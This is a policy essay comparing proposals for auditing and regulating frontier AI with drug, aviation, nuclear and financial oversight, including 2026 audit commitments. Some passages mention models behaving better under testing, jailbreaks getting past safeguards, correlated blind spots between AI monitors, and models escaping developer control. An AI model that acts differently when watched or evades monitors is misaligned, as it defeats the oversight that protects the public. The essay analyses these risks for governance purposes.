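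The most serious difficulty is knowing what to test for. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how often to expect it. AI evaluators have no such figures, and some of the worst outcomes may be ones that no one has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators applied to financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

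Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI has no comparable workforce, and approval powers without enough staff would create a queue, as they did at Britain's Building Safety Regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The FDA had no veto over most drugs in 1906, and the science of clinical trials developed along with its powers. Registration and incident reporting could similarly teach regulators what to measure in AI. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that data centre operators could help detect it. Better tests might also produce something like the FDA's surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a shrinking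 tumour that stand in for the result people care about. Strict rules need not drive the industry abroad, since European drug regulation was once looser than America's and moved towards it.

The paper acknowledges the main weakness of this gradual approach: a severe enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. The FDA's history shows this weakness more clearly than the paper does. The agency's two largest increases in power followed disasters, and Congress could write better laws afterwards because the damage, though terrible, was limited.

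#### What the AI Now Institute likes about the FDA

The AI Now Institute, which convened experts on drugs and AI, is more favourable. It values the FDA mainly for the knowledge it makes companies produce. Before the agency existed, much of the drug industry was as opaque as AI is now, and companies learned how their drugs worked partly because they needed evidence to sell them. The institute would similarly require AI developers to document their models and training data. It also thinks control over market access is a better incentive than fines, which large technology companies can treat as a cost of business.

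Its most distinctive argument is that regulators should ask whether AI products work, as well as whether they are dangerous. The FDA's reassessment of old drugs supports this, since it found nearly a third of the products ineffective. Requiring effectiveness would be sensible for software marketed for picking good job applicants or detecting fraud. A general-purpose model is harder to judge because its developer may not make any specific claim about it.

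The institute accepts this limit. It thinks FDA-style approval suits particular uses of AI much better than the general models behind them, for which financial regulation may be a better guide. Many of the experts it convened concluded that AI did not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". Their view is closer to Carpenter and Ezell's than their enthusiasm suggests. But approving each use separately would do little about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, whatever its makers intended it for.

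In 2024 the institute wrote that AI companies faced no real equivalent of the FDA's control over the market. The export licence that the Commerce Department demanded for Anthropic's model in June 2026 came close to one. But the department had not set a test beforehand, whereas a drug company and the FDA agree in advance on what the company's trials must measure.

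## How far these precedents carry over to AI

A drug company and the FDA can agree in advance on what a trial must measure because the drug will be the same molecule when it goes on sale. Most of the older agencies oversee similarly stable technologies, such as airliners, warheads or chemical plants. AI models are much less stable and differ from older technologies in other ways too. Each difference weakens some lessons from the nine cases but leaves others largely intact.

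### Models that change every week

Developers update their models almost weekly, as Ball (2025) noted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The FAA can spend five to nine years certifying a new airliner because airlines will fly it for decades, but a certificate for an AI model could soon describe a version that nobody uses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warned that even an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them.

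Fast change also makes it hard to decide which models to regulate. Britain's rules for dangerous sites apply above fixed quantities of chemicals, and a tonne of chlorine is as dangerous now as it was forty years ago. But AI abilities get cheaper so quickly that a threshold set for today's most advanced models will soon cover small firms too. Thresholds can also miss advanced models. Many proposed thresholds were based on the computing power used in training. Ball pointed out that they would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which developers improved with extra training after the main run, although those models were plainly among the most advanced.

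Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, and several of the older bodies already do something similar. Europe's aviation agency approves design organisations, and British offshore inspectors examine how an operator manages safety. What an inspector learns about how a company decides to release a model will still be useful after the next update. However, Boeing also had an approved organisation and mostly followed the agreed process, so good procedures don't establish that a particular product is safe. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with a fresh review after each major release or serious incident and automated monitoring in between. Much of the checking would have to be automated, because only automated checks could keep up with weekly updates.

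### The aviation paradox

The FAA predicts how safe an airliner will be before it carries passengers, and it has usually been right. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argued that this ought to be impossible. A critical system on an airliner must run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one copy for that long would take more than 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts for shorter periods and multiply the parts' chances of failure. If a pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and an identical pump can take over, the calculated chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

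As with the fire water on Piper Alpha, the multiplication misleads if one event can disable both pumps. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Tests also differ from real flights in ways engineers may not have thought of. The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, pressure-tested its cabin, but the tests did not reveal how cracks would spread from the corners of its windows, and two aircraft were lost.

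Downer's explanation is that regulators do not really rely on the tests. Airliners have kept the same basic design for almost seventy years, and manufacturers put electronic flight controls in passenger jets only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Investigators study every crash, and their findings usually apply to new aircraft because they closely resemble earlier ones. In practice, the FAA looks at how earlier aircraft performed, checks that the changes are small, and assumes the new one will be about as reliable.

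Concorde, the supersonic airliner, departed from the standard airliner design. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before one crashed near Paris in 2000. Downer concluded that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is limited evidence for that, but it is suggestive. If Concorde's crash rate had been one per million flights, roughly that of ordinary airliners at the time, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 5 percent.

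Downer cared most about nuclear reactors. The world had only about 400 before the Fukushima accident, in many different designs, so their regulators have to predict safety from tests and models. Serious accidents have been far more common than the official calculations implied. He cites one estimate of a meltdown for every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation.

The 737 MAX crashes, which happened after Downer wrote, fit his account well. The FAA treated MCAS as a small change to a proven design, but it turned out to be a large one.

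#### Where AI fits

A popular AI model can handle millions of conversations a day, so it builds up a service record much faster than a reactor does. For common faults, such as wrong answers to medical questions, this record could be better than any in aviation. It is much less useful for rare disasters. If a model has handled 100 million conversations without causing a disaster, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 million, which would mean about 30 disasters in the next billion conversations. The developer will probably replace the model before its record is long enough to be reassuring, and the successor may have abilities that the old model lacked.

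People deliberately try to make AI models fail. Passengers very rarely attack the aircraft they are flying in, but criminals look for requests that get past a model's safeguards, so its behavior in a typical conversation is a poor guide to its worst behavior. A model may also behave better when it is being tested than in ordinary use.

Multiplying small risks together also works less well for AI. If a developer uses one AI model to watch another, and each misses 1 dangerous action in 100, the two together would miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But two copies of the same model, or two models trained on similar data, will tend to miss the same things, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

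These problems weaken the case for copying aircraft certification more than any other precedent. Accident investigation carries over better because findings about how a company runs its tests will probably apply to later models, even though findings about one model's quirks may not. For example, Anthropic's tests in 2026 went wrong because an environment had an unexpected internet connection, and a rule to check for one would suit every later model.

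Downer also wanted nuclear regulators to plan for accidents instead of relying on calculations that made them seem negligible. American evacuation plans, for example, assumed small leaks. This lesson applies fairly directly to AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already assumes that some attacks will succeed and prepares to help the victims, and an AI institute could do the same.

### One model, many uses

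Each of BRE's fire tests covered one wall, and the FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses. A farmer and a bomb-maker might ask the same question about fertiliser, and whether the answer does harm depends on who is asking. This weakens any system that approves a product for a stated purpose. It also makes a complete safety case very hard to write, since the author would have to specify the conditions in which the argument holds.

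The obvious alternative is to regulate each use of AI separately. Ball thought such rules could easily become onerous, and that even good ones would not deal with dangers that arise while a company is developing a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four very different risks: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or users' data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They suggest that auditors form consortia, partly because few organisations have experts in all four.

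The British approach to workplace safety handles this problem better because it does not need a list of uses. The law puts a duty on whoever creates a risk, and HSE already applies this duty to employers that use AI. Parliament could impose a similar duty on AI developers within a year or two, but the agreed good practice that HSE's inspectors rely on would probably take much longer to develop.

### What an expert costs

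UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. More than half of the top salary was a special technical allowance, because ordinary civil service pay would have been far too low. Anthropic's advertisements for research posts in San Francisco that year commonly started above $300,000, well over UK AISI's top salary, and recruits also received shares.

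Share awards make the gap in pay much wider. The *Wall Street Journal* calculated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. At that average, UK AISI's whole yearly budget of about $80 million to $90 million would cover awards for at most 60 people, and the institute has a little over 100 technical staff. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and Meta replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, but even one such bonus would exceed the institute's budget.

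Higher pay helped Britain's nuclear inspectorate to recruit, but it is unlikely to be enough for AI, because no government will match the share awards of an AI company whose value is rising quickly. UK AISI has still recruited strong people, because some of them care more about the work than the money, but many will probably leave after a few years. An AI institute probably cannot keep scientists on the same problem for forty years, as the American weapons laboratories did.

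High turnover also makes conflicts of interest harder to control. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. This is a reasonable safeguard, but in a field with so few experts, every such rule shrinks the pool of people an auditor can hire.

Governments have an advantage with AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas HSE has to oversee more than a million employers. Ball argued that this lets the law reach AI companies without a huge increase in the number of officials. An institute with 100 good people could know every one of these companies well, which no factory inspectorate has ever managed in its own industry.

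### Does an analogy have to be close?

AI governance researchers have argued for years about whether comparisons with other technologies are useful, and most of the argument has been about nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. These works cover the early years of nuclear technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

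Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different. Nuclear weapons are one kind of device, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Inspectors can detect uranium but would struggle to detect software. Governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI. No event has persuaded the world of AI's dangers the way the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they matter less than the critics suppose, because most authors don't propose copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one of the works she reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Still others use history to make ambitious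 ideas respectable, since serious people in the 1940s proposed that countries give up control of a technology.

Finding where a comparison fails can also be useful. Many writers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and concluded that it would not work well for software. Some then looked for the part of AI that most resembles uranium and settled on advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

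Hatz's defence is right about concepts and useful failures, but weaker on warnings and on making bold ideas respectable. A warning depends on similarity between the cases just as much as a recommendation does. The failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence about AI only if its causes, such as rivalry between two great powers, are present again. Making bold ideas respectable is a form of persuasion, and historical examples can make bad ideas respectable as easily as good ones.

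She also found that authors have shifted from comparing AI to the discovery of fission towards comparing it to later treaties and safety regulation, and suggested that AI may change faster than researchers can find the right comparison. The newest works in her review, on domestic safety rules, were the most optimistic about borrowing from precedents. In one approach they describe, private firms would audit a developer's management and security, while a public body would test the most dangerous abilities itself. Congress and AI companies are now debating several such arrangements.

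### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, borrows its structure from the way large American companies handle their accounts. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers a company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

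The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The commitments are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

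In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire" the auditors, so each company, rather than the government, will apparently choose and pay its own. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI audits, objected in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She has a commercial interest in strict qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

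Financial auditing had the same gap until Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most other services to the companies they audit. The AI accord has adopted auditing without either safeguard.

The scope of the audits may matter even more. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, so it could truthfully report that a company follows all its procedures without knowing whether its model is dangerous.

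CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Four proposals would organise the auditors differently.

### Certifiers that compete for clients

Ball, who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan, proposed that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary. If one of these bodies found that a developer met a high standard of care, the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The government could license several bodies and stop writing technical rules itself.

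The scheme resembles the FAA's use of designees, except that the certifier works for a separate company. Ball argued that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI, so several approaches should compete. A private body could also pass safety research between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

Competition is also the main weakness of Ball's proposal, because certifiers have a reason to please the developers who choose them. BRE had a similar reason to please its foam manufacturers, even though it had no British competitor. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but its protection from lawsuits would make lenient certification more harmful. Defenders of the FAA's system have long argued that manufacturers take care because crashes lead to lawsuits. Under Ball's scheme,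 certification would remove some of that pressure, and a lenient certifier would not replace it. Victims of a badly certified developer would also find it harder to get compensation, while a developer that stayed out of the scheme would still face the courts.

### Grades of assurance

Brundage and colleagues are concerned that readers of an audit cannot tell how thorough it was. Accountants already distinguish a full audit from a "review", which gives less confidence. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

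The paper recommends that all advanced AI meet the first level, which matches the best current practice, and that the leading companies aim for the second in the near term. Auditors would need access to a model's internal workings, training records and staff. To protect trade secrets, the most sensitive documents could be read by only a few auditors, on the company's premises. The paper also proposes a public body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created after the Enron scandal.

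The grades would make it harder for a company to present a quick check as a deep one. But nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels, which would matter most for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Customers may also misread the grades. A high level means that the auditors looked hard, so a dangerous model could still receive one. Celotex's customers took a narrow fire test as approval of the foam itself, and Desai expects customers to make the same mistake with AI audits of limited scope. The audits could also be too expensive for small developers. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from more auditing, although several also have more practical experience of it than anyone in government.

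### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

FINRA is a private organisation that most American stockbroking firms have to join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them, while the SEC supervises it. An AI version might set testing standards, accredit evaluators and investigate weak safeguards. A federal agency would make the final decision on blocking a release. Supporters expect industry experts to write better rules than officials could, and to update them nearly as fast as the models change.

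The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has made the most developed case against copying FINRA. It argues that self-regulation tends to turn into ordinary government regulation. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The exchanges left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and punishments.

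The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving a private body the power to coerce people unless public officials keep ultimate control. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have at least as much power over its members as FINRA does. If the government supervised it loosely, the courts might object, but close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

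Cato would instead charter several specialised private evaluators, each under an agency that knows the subject, such as the health department for biological risks. CAISI would define which models are covered and set a minimum standard of testing. A federal agency would still decide whether to punish a company or block a release. Separating the investigators from the enforcers makes sense, and Congress had similar reasons for moving the NTSB out of the transport department. But a general-purpose model would need several evaluators, and no existing agency is responsible for some of the worst risks, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. Cato does not say who would test for those. Its plan also gives CAISI two demanding jobs, although CAISI has a small budget and no legal powers.

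The small number of major AI companies is another problem for an AI version of FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on the rest. An AI body might have six important members, and each could threaten to leave or could use its influence over the rules to burden smaller competitors.

### A clearing house that assigns the auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that companies should not choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system, so no auditor would depend on a particular client for its income. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with car safety, where credible crash-test results come from independent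 testers.

This design has the best evidence of the four. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more accurate when researchers assigned them to firms at random and paid them from a central fund, although the researchers also rechecked some of the audits. The result depended on auditors wanting repeat business from the firms they inspected, and AI auditors have the same incentive.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies instead. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never set up the scheme. Banks and rating agencies both preferred the old system, and AI companies may also prefer to choose and pay their own evaluators. An opt-in fee would not help much if the companies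 with the most to hide stayed out.

There are also very few qualified AI auditors, so the clearing house might have only three or four to choose from. A developer could reasonably object to showing its secrets to a firm that had audited its main competitor the month before.

Political pressure is probably the strongest objection. Garcia and Siegel Singh acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is one reason they want private auditors to do the testing. But the clearing house would still decide which auditors could work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about the dangers of AI. An administration that agreed with these critics could refuse to accredit those evaluators. The clearing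 house would need protection from the president as well as from the companies, because recent presidents have interfered with such bodies. In 2026, for example, the White House removed the head of CAISI after four days.
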